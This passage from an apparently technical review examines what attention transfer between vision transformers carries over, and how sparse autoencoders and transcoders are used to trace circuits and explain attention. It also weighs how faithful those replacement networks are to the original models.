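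Still, the student doesn't need the exact maps. A student that copied only the teacher's queries and learned its own keys reached 85.6% accuracy, better than one that copied the maps. Its maps were only somewhat similar to the teacher's, and Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why this works so well.

### Whether the student relearns the teacher's features

Li and colleagues tested whether a student given so much guidance simply reconstructs the teacher's features. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same images. It gives 1 for identical arrangements, even if one is rotated relative to the other, and 0 for unrelated ones. The students' layers differed from those of the fine-tuned model about as much as the layers of a model trained from scratch did.

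The predictions differed too. Averaging the output probabilities of the distilled student and the fine-tuned model raised accuracy from 85.7% to 86.3%, which would not happen if both made the same mistakes. This is weaker evidence, since averaging usually helps a little with any two separately trained networks. The alignment measure can also miss information that two networks store in different forms. Still, the tests together make it unlikely that the student had become a copy of the teacher.

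A student trained to match the teacher's features (its residual stream) instead of its attention maps reached only 81.3%. It is unclear whether this is better than training from scratch, which scored 79.7% in the same comparison but 83.0% in the main experiment. The features of an MAE are also a poor target for a classifier, since fine-tuning changes them considerably in the second half of the network. The result is therefore weak evidence about teachers whose features already suit the task.

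### Where the maps were not enough

The match between distillation and fine-tuning held for ordinary ImageNet photographs. It broke down when the students had to learn a dataset that the teacher had never seen, or when the test images were unusual:

| Task | Scratch | Copied maps | Distilled maps | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 75.9% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 79.9% |
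| iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 32.0% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 51.9% | 57.5% | 56.8% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.0% | 43.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 72.4% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 76.4% |

The iNaturalist students trained on that dataset's photographs of plant and animal species, with an ImageNet teacher. The other rows test models trained on ImageNet. Using the teacher's maps improved results in every case, but fine-tuning improved them more. This gap is notable on the ImageNet variants because the distilled and fine-tuned models were equally accurate on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher's features contribute something to robustness that its maps do not.

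The gain from copying also depended on the teacher. With MoCo-v3 as the teacher, copying gave a ViT-L 82.5%, slightly less than training from scratch. Copying from a Base-size MAE teacher also did slightly worse than training from scratch (82.0%, compared with 82.5%). Distillation still gave small gains in both cases. Among the larger models, copying worked best with FLIP, reaching 86.6%. FLIP learns from images and captions, much as CLIP does.

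### Teachers whose attention does not transfer

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 model families in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. Students trained for 20 epochs, or passes through ImageNet, as did the baseline, a student of the same size without a teacher. Students beat the baseline with teachers from seven families: DeiT, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, iBOT, SigLIP2 and SAM. They fell below it, with both copying and distillation, when the teachers came from the other four: DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2. Differences from the baseline ranged from a gain of 13.9 points to a loss of 5.1.

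The gains look larger than those in the 2024 study mainly because the training was short. After 20 epochs, a ViT-S without a teacher classified only 63.1% of images correctly, so much of the gain may be faster learning. Short training is less likely to explain the losses, because when Qin and colleagues continued training for 100 epochs with two of the failing teachers, the students stayed below the baseline throughout.

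All four failing families have parts that the standard student lacks. In both kinds of DINOv2, LayerScale multiplies each coordinate of a layer's output by a learned factor before the output is added to the residual stream. CLIP normalises the tokens one extra time before the first block. BEiTv2 has LayerScale and also a relative position bias, which adds a learned number to each attention score based on the offset between the two patches.

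When Qin and colleagues added the missing parts to the student, with random starting values, all four families beat the baseline. For the small DINOv2, copying rose from −3.2 points to +13.7, and distillation from −1.5 to +10.2. BEiTv2 needed both of its parts, since either one alone left the student below the baseline. The parts did not help without a teacher, and LayerScale lowered a ViT-S from 63.1% to 60.1%. The gains are relative to a baseline with the same parts, so about three of the 13.7 points come from this lower starting point.

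Other explanations fit the results less well. Changing the distillation loss did not help, and the training task doesn't separate the two groups, since SigLIP2 learns from captions, as CLIP does, but transfers well. The quality of the maps doesn't separate them either, because a map that looks better to a person can be worse for a student to learn from. When Qin and colleagues tested how well the last layer's attention located objects, the Base-size DINOv2 scored 69.8% and DeiT 51.6%, yet DeiT's attention helped the student and DINOv2's harmed it.

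The case for architecture would be stronger if the teachers differed only in architecture. Nobody has yet trained a DINOv2 or CLIP without the extra parts to see whether its attention transfers to a standard student. Qin and colleagues propose a smaller version of this experiment as future work.

### Copying maps or copying weights

"Copying" attention also means different things in different studies. Li and colleagues copy the teacher's attention maps, whereas Qin and colleagues define attention copy as copying the teacher's attention projection weights and keeping them frozen. If the student's token vectors differ from the teacher's, the same query and key matrices produce different attention weights. A student with frozen matrices would get the teacher's rule for routing and have to learn features that suit that rule.

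Elsewhere the paper describes copying as if the student received the maps. In one test, the last three layers reuse the teacher's map from an earlier layer. It is therefore unclear from the paper which procedure produced the copying results.

The division into seven and four families holds whether copying meant copying maps or copying weights, because distillation compares maps explicitly and gave the same division. The explanation for the failures is less certain. Under distillation, the standard student matched the failing teachers' maps closely in early layers but diverged sharply in the last three, while a student with the added parts matched them throughout. Qin and colleagues conclude that this divergence is why transfer fails. But a student that receives the maps directly cannot diverge from them. If copying meant copying maps, the small DINOv2's maps were harmful even when reproduced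 exactly, and the cause must lie in what the student could do with them. If it meant copying weights, the student's maps could have diverged during copying too, and the copying results are weak evidence about the value of the maps.

The divergence doesn't seem to fully explain the student's shortfall. When the last three layers were free to learn their own attention, the student still ended 3.7 points below the baseline with copying and 3.2 points below with distillation.

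### Starting with only attention or only feed-forward weights

In a separate test, Qin and colleagues did set out to transfer weights. They gave a student the teacher's attention weights, its feed-forward weights, both or neither, and then trained the whole network:

| Weights taken from the teacher | DeiT-S | DINOv2-S | CLIP-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.0% | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| Attention only | 71.7% | 63.7% | 69.4% |
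| Feed-forward only | 77.7% | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| Both | 79.3% | 71.0% | 80.1% |

The feed-forward weights helped with every teacher, while the attention weights helped only with DeiT. This doesn't contradict the success of attention maps in the 2024 study, because the two experiments measure different things. The feed-forward layers hold about twice as many weights as the attention layers, so they pass on more. Attention weights also depend on the features they act on. The clearest example is CLIP, whose attention weights lowered the student's score by 0.9 points on their own but raised it by 5.4 points once the student also had CLIP's feed-forward weights. A poor result for attention weights alone therefore doesn't prove that the routing was unimportant.

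Qin, Yang and colleagues (*Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, 2026) separate weights from routing more cleanly. They transferred DeiT models to students with linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a calculation that takes less compute. Copying the query, key and value matrices changed the ImageNet accuracy of four Base-size students by between −1.2 and +0.2 points. But training small students to match the output of the teacher's attention layers closed most of the gap to the original model on most of the datasets tested. The exception was a small set of flower photographs, where the students probably had too few examples to learn the features.

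Copying the feed-forward weights also gave most of the benefit, and when both methods were used together, the copied attention matrices were nearly redundant. This supports the view that routing can transfer without the weights that produce it. But an attention layer's output also contains the value vectors, so the students that matched it also received some of the teacher's features.

The importance of feed-forward weights may also be particular to vision. *Breaking the Scale Barrier* (2026) extracts the smoothly varying part of a large model's weights and uses it to initialize a smaller model. For a small DeiT, the feed-forward weights alone gave 54.8% on ImageNet, close to the 55.3% from all weights. For the language model BERT, the attention weights alone gave an average score of 63.6 on a set of language tasks, compared with 58.1 from the feed-forward weights alone and 64.6 from all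 weights.

### Near-perfect copies and robustness

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, investigated why students with distilled attention do worse on unusual images. The experiments were small, with a ViT-S, an MAE teacher of the same size and a 100-class version of ImageNet. Ponnock trained three models from scratch, fine-tuned three from the teacher's weights and trained three with distilled attention.

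The distilled students copied the teacher's attention closely, so a poor copy does not explain their weaker robustness. The study measures the distance between two attention maps by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if they are equal. On new images, the average distance from the teacher was 0.017 for the distilled students, 1.65 for the fine-tuned models and 2.15 for those trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models ended about a hundred times further from the teacher's attention than the distilled students did, although they had started with it.

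Ponnock measures robustness as accuracy on unusual images divided by accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes, averaged over the four ImageNet variants. Before the experiments, the study set 0.01 as the smallest gap that would count. Training stopped when accuracy had barely improved for 25 epochs. Because the distilled students stopped at very different times, Ponnock later repeated their runs for the full 300 epochs:

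| Distilled student | Stopped at epoch | Gap to fine-tuned model when stopped | Gap after 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 220 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 290 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

With full training, the gap fell below the threshold for two students and stayed just above it for the third. The first student's robustness rose from 0.437 to 0.490, while the measured structure of its attention hardly changed. The improvement must have come from elsewhere in the network, most likely from the features the student was still learning. This is the best evidence in the study that the robustness comes from features, although Ponnock did not examine them. No one has tested whether longer training would also close the gap for the ViT-L of Li and colleagues.

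The gap remained on some kinds of images. After full training, the fine-tuned models still led by 2.5 to 3.8 points on ImageNet-A, while the distilled students led on ImageNet-R. On images with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, the one fine-tuned model tested scored 0.755 and the distilled students scored about 0.71.

The result also depends on measuring robustness by dividing one accuracy by the other. Other researchers define robustness as doing better on unusual images than expected from a model's accuracy on ordinary ones. When Ponnock recalculated the early gaps this way, two of the three changed sign, and students that had trained for longer looked less robust rather than more. The comparisons after full training are more reliable because the models then had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary images.

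Ponnock then changed the attention patterns directly by adding a loss term that made the attention of different tokens in the same image less alike. At its strongest setting, the term lowered their similarity by 0.025, about half the difference between the distilled and fine-tuned models. At equal accuracy, average robustness changed by less than one point at every setting, with no trend.

This null result is weaker than the first two findings. With three students per setting, the uncertainty was ±2.6 to ±7.7 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. The intervention also lowered the similarity, whereas the more robust fine-tuned models had a higher one. Most importantly, the intervention left nearly all of the routing in place. Even at the strongest setting, the students' maps were as close to the teacher's as before (0.014). The experiment makes it unlikely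 that this one property of attention explains the robustness gap, but it doesn't show that routing as a whole is unimportant. The damage from untrained and averaged maps in the 2024 study suggests that routing does matter.

### Why a useful map may not explain a prediction

The three transfer studies agree more than their titles suggest. Students given good routing learned good features much more easily, provided they had a suitable architecture and enough labelled images. Students without the teacher's features did worse when the data was less familiar or they had less training. These results don't support dividing a model's knowledge into fixed shares of routing and features, because each depends on the other in a trained model.

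The success of attention transfer does not show that attention maps explain a model's predictions, even if the maps are enough for a student to recover the model's full accuracy. A training signal has to be useful on average over many images, and it works through everything the student learns from it. An explanation has to identify what one model's output depended on for one image.

In the study by Ponnock, the first distilled student's accuracy on ordinary images was 82.5% at the checkpoint chosen when training stopped early and 88.5% after full training. On at least 6% of the images, the later version was therefore right where the earlier one had been wrong. Both versions had learned to reproduce the same teacher's attention maps almost perfectly, so an attention map would hardly show what changed those answers.

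The same problem arises in the attention copy experiments of Li and colleagues, where the student model has the same attention maps as its teacher for every image but has learned its own value vectors and features. A bright patch in the map could raise the score of a class in one model and lower it in the other. The same map could thus be a faithful explanation of one model and a misleading one of the other, and only a faithfulness test on each model would show which is which.

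An attention map's failure to transfer is not evidence against it either. DINOv2's attention hurt the performance of a standard student model, but DINOv2 computes its own outputs with that same attention, and a student with LayerScale learned well from it.

Ponnock concludes that attention maps show "where a model looks, not what it knows". Attention to a late patch token does not necessarily show which part of the image the model is using, since that token may contain information from anywhere in the image. Attention maps also do not show what individual neurons have learned. Labels made for the teacher's neurons would not carry over to a student with the same maps, because the student's neurons learned their own features from random starting weights.

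## Replacing feed-forward layers with sparse features

Neurons are hard to explain, partly because many are polysemantic. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate part of the model with sparse features, units that are easier to label. These features can describe what a feed-forward layer computes more clearly than its neurons do. But most of them also work on one token at a time so, like neurons, they don't show why an attention head draws on one patch rather than another.

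### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite a token's vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$z = \phi(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The vector z has many more entries than x, but φ sets most of them to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Each entry is one feature's activation, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the feature adds. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, often with a penalty for using many features. An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it.

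A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input vector, so it can replace the layer.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used CLTs to study language models. If x_i is the input of feed-forward layer i and y_j the output of layer j, the CLT computes

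$$z_i = \phi(E_i\,x_i), \qquad \hat y_j = \sum_{i\le j} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\,i\to j}\, z_i$$

and training minimises

$$\mathrm{Loss} = \sum_j \lVert \hat y_j - y_j\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sum_n \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i,n}\rVert\, z_{i,n}\big)$$

Here W_dec,i,n concatenates all the output vectors of feature n in layer i, and c and λ are constants. The tanh levels off at 1, so the second term roughly counts the active features. Versions that keep only the k largest activations don't need this term.

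### Replacing CLIP's feed-forward layers

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026). Each CLT had 12,288 features per layer, four times the number of neurons. The best version for ViT-B/32 kept the 128 largest positive activations at each token.

Across models, datasets and sparsity methods, the CLTs accounted for 85% to 95% of the variance in the feed-forward outputs. For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, the figure was at least 96% in the first and last layers, but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9 (counting from 0). ViT-B/16 was easier to imitate, perhaps because its smaller patches contain simpler content.

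Chatzoudis and colleagues then ran CLIP with the CLT's outputs in place of the real feed-forward outputs. They replaced only the feed-forward layers. CLIP's own attention layers still ran, and computed their queries, keys and values from a residual stream that now contained the CLT's errors. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for the version with 128 active features:

| Dataset and model | Intact | All layers, class token only | All layers, all tokens | Last five layers, all tokens |
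|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, B/32 | 61.65% | 61.74% | 51.12% | 62.08% |
| CIFAR-100, B/16 | 65.97% | 65.92% | 58.82% | 65.56% |
| COCO, B/32 | 43.12% | 43.36% | 39.12% | 43.10% |
| COCO, B/16 | 43.56% | 43.62% | 42.08% | 43.58% |
| ImageNet-100, B/32 | 80.42% | 80.86% | 68.90% | 80.44% |
| ImageNet-100, B/16 | 84.34% | 84.02% | 80.94% | 84.32% |

Replacing the outputs at the class token alone barely reduced accuracy, but this is an easy test, since Gandelsman and colleagues had found that averaging out the direct effects of all feed-forward layers lowers CLIP's accuracy by only one to three points. Replacing the outputs at every token lowered accuracy by up to 11.5 points, mainly because of errors at patch tokens in early layers. These errors build up through the network and can change where later heads attend. With ViT-B/32, ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer,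 did somewhat better than the CLT in this hardest setting on all three datasets (70.10% on ImageNet-100, for example).

Some changes in the predictions also don't show up in the accuracies. In one test on CIFAR-100, replacing the class token's feed-forward outputs in all layers left accuracy unchanged but changed 10.4% of the predictions.

### Where each token's features come from

Because a CLT's reconstruction is a sum over source layers, one can calculate how much each layer i contributes to the output at layer j:

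$$C_{i\to j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\langle W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\,i\to j} z_i,\ \hat y_j\rangle}{\lVert \hat y_j\rVert^2}\right]$$

The average runs over images and tokens. The scores for one target layer sum to 1, and a layer has a negative score if its contribution opposes the total. At patch tokens, each feed-forward output drew mainly on features of its own layer. At the class token, it drew on features from many layers, and several early layers scored at least as high as the last one.

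Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the class token's final representation combines information from across the network. The scores support a narrower claim, because they cover only the last feed-forward layer's output. They leave out everything attention layers add to the class token, which makes up most of the direct contribution to CLIP's output.

Some of the credit given to early layers may not reflect image information. The CLT's formula has no constant term, so its features must also supply the part of each output that is the same for every image. Early layers could do this well, since the class token contains little image information at that stage. Subtracting the average output before computing the scores would test this.

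Removing layers shows that the scores identify something the model uses. Removing the highest-scoring source layer from the last feed-forward output of ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the four highest-scoring layers gave 80.56%. The effects were smaller on the other two datasets, and on CIFAR-100, keeping four layers lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

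A CLT may also spread credit over more layers than the model does. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model with a known multi-step circuit, which a CLT rewrote as a sum of one-step circuits. The output was the same, but the explanation no longer showed the real steps. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this, because one feature that writes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features. Ameisen and colleagues give a similar example from a language model, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT's graph reduced this to features in layer 1.

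### What circuit tracing holds fixed

Circuit tracing uses transcoder features to draw a graph of how a model reached one output. Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replaced model in two ways for each input. They add the transcoder's errors back in as separate nodes, so the outputs match the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features.

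Suppose feature s is active at patch p, and feature t at patch q in a later layer. If a single head connects them, and one leaves out normalisation, the edge between them is

$$\mathrm{edge}_{s\to t} = a_s\; A_{qp}\; \big(e_t\cdot W_O W_V\, d_s\big)$$

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s the vector it writes, and e_t the pattern that t responds to. With more heads or layers in between, the edge is a sum over all such paths. The formula has the same structure as a neuron's second-order effect, except that it ends at another feature instead of the model's output.

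The formula takes the attention weight A_qp as given. The graph therefore shows what information moved from p to q, but not why the head gave p that weight. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which traces circuits in language models this way, notes that freezing attention makes the direct effects exact but ignores how features change the attention patterns.

A feature can also seem unimportant in such a graph even if the prediction depends on it. If a head's key matrix responds to a feature but its value matrix does not, the edge through that head is zero, even though removing the feature could change where the head attends. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happened when a model completed the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suggest it mainly affected where the model attended. In a ViT, sparse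 features that played the role of register neurons would be just as easy to miss.

### Circuits in vision models

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, traced circuits inside the image encoders of OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and DINOv2. They hypothesised that a model recognises abstract concepts such as "angry" in icons by using concrete things that stand for them, such as fire or an upset face. They trained a transcoder for each layer, then traced contributions backwards from the concept's score through all positive edges.

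In CLIP, colour and shape features dominated throughout, but the share of features for objects, abstract ideas and text grew with depth. CLIP processed icons with written words through a distinct route, from visual features to text features, which was much weaker in DINOv2. The measure assigned much of the credit for the prediction to the early and middle layers, but it is biased towards early layers because it passes each feature's credit back to the features before it.

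Interventions support the claim that CLIP uses these features. When Ding and colleagues added strong noise to the features on paths that carried half of the credit, the probability of the correct concept fell about sevenfold, while the same noise on random features had almost no effect. The evidence for the labels is weaker because they allowed a feature's label to name only things that another model had found in the icon, so every label was bound to look plausible.

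The circuits are also complex for a sparse method, since each transcoder kept 1,024 features active, a third as many as the layer has neurons. The researchers averaged activations over all patches, so a circuit can link "fire" to "angry" without showing which patch contained the fire or which head carried the information.

Other studies trace circuits in vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trained transcoders for all 34 feed-forward layers in the language part of Gemma-3-4B. Features that combined visual and semantic content appeared only in the higher layers. Changing features in the circuits changed the model's answers, which is evidence that the circuits affect its output.

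But Yang and colleagues froze the attention patterns and did not decompose the vision transformer that processes the image. They used attention rollout to find out which part of the image each of the transformer's 256 output tokens represents. The interpretation of a visual feature therefore depends partly on a heat-map method that did poorly in faithfulness tests on a ViT.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) compares transcoders with SAEs in the same model. Both methods scored image patches by how much they contributed to a word in a caption. In the examples shown, removing the patches selected with transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those selected with SAEs.

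The control experiment is less convincing. It paired images with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?", and removing the highest-scoring patches changed nothing. Removing any other patches would presumably have changed nothing either, since the answer doesn't depend on the image. The traced circuits had few connections from the image to the answer, which is more relevant.

Damianos and colleagues also tried to use the shape of a circuit to predict whether an answer was hallucinated. They found a weak signal in a small sample of 150 answers. Their classifier reached an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Circuits for hallucinated answers covered slightly shorter distances between tokens (64.5 positions on average, compared with 69.6).

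*DifFRACT* (2026) also applies the method to image generators, tracing transcoder features in diffusion models such as FLUX. In these models, influence on the output shifts from text features to image features as the picture forms.

### Breaking down what attention carries

The same tools can help explain attention itself when applied to attention layers. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on the concatenated outputs of all heads in a layer, before the output matrix is applied. Each feature's direction then has one section per head, and the length of a section shows how strongly that head contributes to the feature.

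They used this to examine all 144 heads of the language model GPT-2 Small, and estimated that at least 90% had several unrelated roles. About 80% of the features they sampled were interpretable. One can also split a feature's activation by source token, but only by holding the attention weights fixed, so the features describe what the heads carry but don't explain why the heads attended where they did.

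*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces the whole attention layer with a sparse version called Lorsa. For each layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, Lorsa has about 6,000 heads in place of the original 12. Each head can write in only one direction, and only 64 are active at each token. About a quarter of the learned heads had a role that the original model spread over several heads.

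Lorsa has its own queries and keys, so one can ask why each of its heads attends to a token. But it is trained only to match the original layer's output, and its query and key matrices aren't simply copies of the model's. A Lorsa head may therefore attend to a token for a different reason than the original heads do.

Anthropic's multitoken transcoders, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, avoid that problem by giving each feature a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. However, they don't explain how the model computes those patterns.

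### Explaining the attention scores

The method of Kamath and colleagues addresses the question of why a head attended to a token. They use SAEs to write the residual stream as a sum of features at both the reading token i and the source token j. Leaving out scaling, the attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$q_i\cdot k_j = \sum_f\sum_g a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\; v_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_g \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

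where v_f and v_g are the features' directions. A large positive term means that this pair of features drew the head's attention to token j.

One example shows how much a graph with frozen attention can leave out. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph traced the answer back to fairly generic features at the word "banana", which didn't clearly explain why the answers differed. The difference was in the attention heads, where one group attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another when it didn't. The pairs "yellow" with "banana" and "red" with "banana" had opposite effects on the two groups' scores. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

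The method explains scores before the softmax, so it doesn't fully explain the attention weights. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that kept attention away from competing tokens.

The number of feature pairs may be a greater problem for images. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) published a toolkit with ready-made SAEs for all layers of CLIP and DINO models, as well as transcoders for CLIP. They found that SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32 needed about 500 active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 Small. SAEs limited to 64 or 128 active features still had some polysemantic features. With 500 active features at each of two patches, a single attention score would be a sum of 250,000 terms. Most of these terms might be negligible, but this would need to be checked.

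Working with the query and key matrices directly avoids these long lists. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys in language models into a few interpretable parts. A head's score is high when the query and key match within these parts. The closest counterparts for ViTs are the paired directions of Pan and colleagues and the split into content and position in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*.

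The table shows where the studies discussed here tested each method:

| Method | Explains why a head attended to a token | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on token vectors | No | ViTs and language models |
| Transcoders and CLTs | No | ViTs and language models |
| SAEs on attention outputs | No | Language models |
| Lorsa | Only for its own heads | Language models |
| Multitoken transcoders | No | Language models |
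| Scores split into pairs of SAE features | Yes, before the softmax | Language models |
| Scores split into paired directions | Partly, before the softmax | ViTs |

The ViT architecture allows researchers to apply the language-model methods. The sum over pairs is simpler in most ViTs than in many language models, because most ViTs add the position embedding to the token, so it appears in the residual stream, whereas many language models apply position while computing the attention scores.

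### Whether the replacement is faithful

All these explanations describe a second network, so their accuracy depends on how closely it matches the original. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) argues that researchers usually test this match on ordinary inputs and ignore inputs chosen to break it. Ladner and Althoff searched for rewordings that changed the active features of SAEs and transcoders in five families of language models. They measured the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after rewording, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (all the same). Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and method. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54.

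They also propose a formal standard. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to a feed-forward layer on a set of inputs H if

$$\lVert \mathrm{FeedForward}(x) - \mathrm{Transcoder}(x)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{for every } x \in H$$

The norm is the largest error in any coordinate. Searching for bad inputs gives a lower bound on the smallest valid δ, and a program that checks whole regions of inputs at once gives a guaranteed upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds grew in later layers, and the gap was generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs. Training one SAE with this standard in mind reduced the guaranteed upper bound by about 90%.

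Some of the changes in active features come from the model rather than the replacement. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the rewordings that swapped one word for a synonym, and a faithful replacement should change along with the model. Even after the new training, they could guarantee that features would stay the same for only two or three of the top 20, and they attribute this low number to the model.

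Earlier work on circuit tracing partly answers the critique, because error nodes correct the replacement for each input and researchers can check a circuit by intervening in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Ladner and Althoff object that correcting each input separately partly defeats the purpose of finding a mechanism that holds across inputs. Tests by Ameisen and colleagues give this objection some support. When they disturbed the model and its replacement in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but drifted far apart over more layers.

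The critique covers only replacements for feed-forward layers and the residual stream. Ladner and Althoff leave out attention because they consider it usually interpretable already, since one can see which tokens each token attends to. In vision transformers, this reading is unreliable because a patch that is bright in the attention map may contribute little to the output or contain information from elsewhere in the image.
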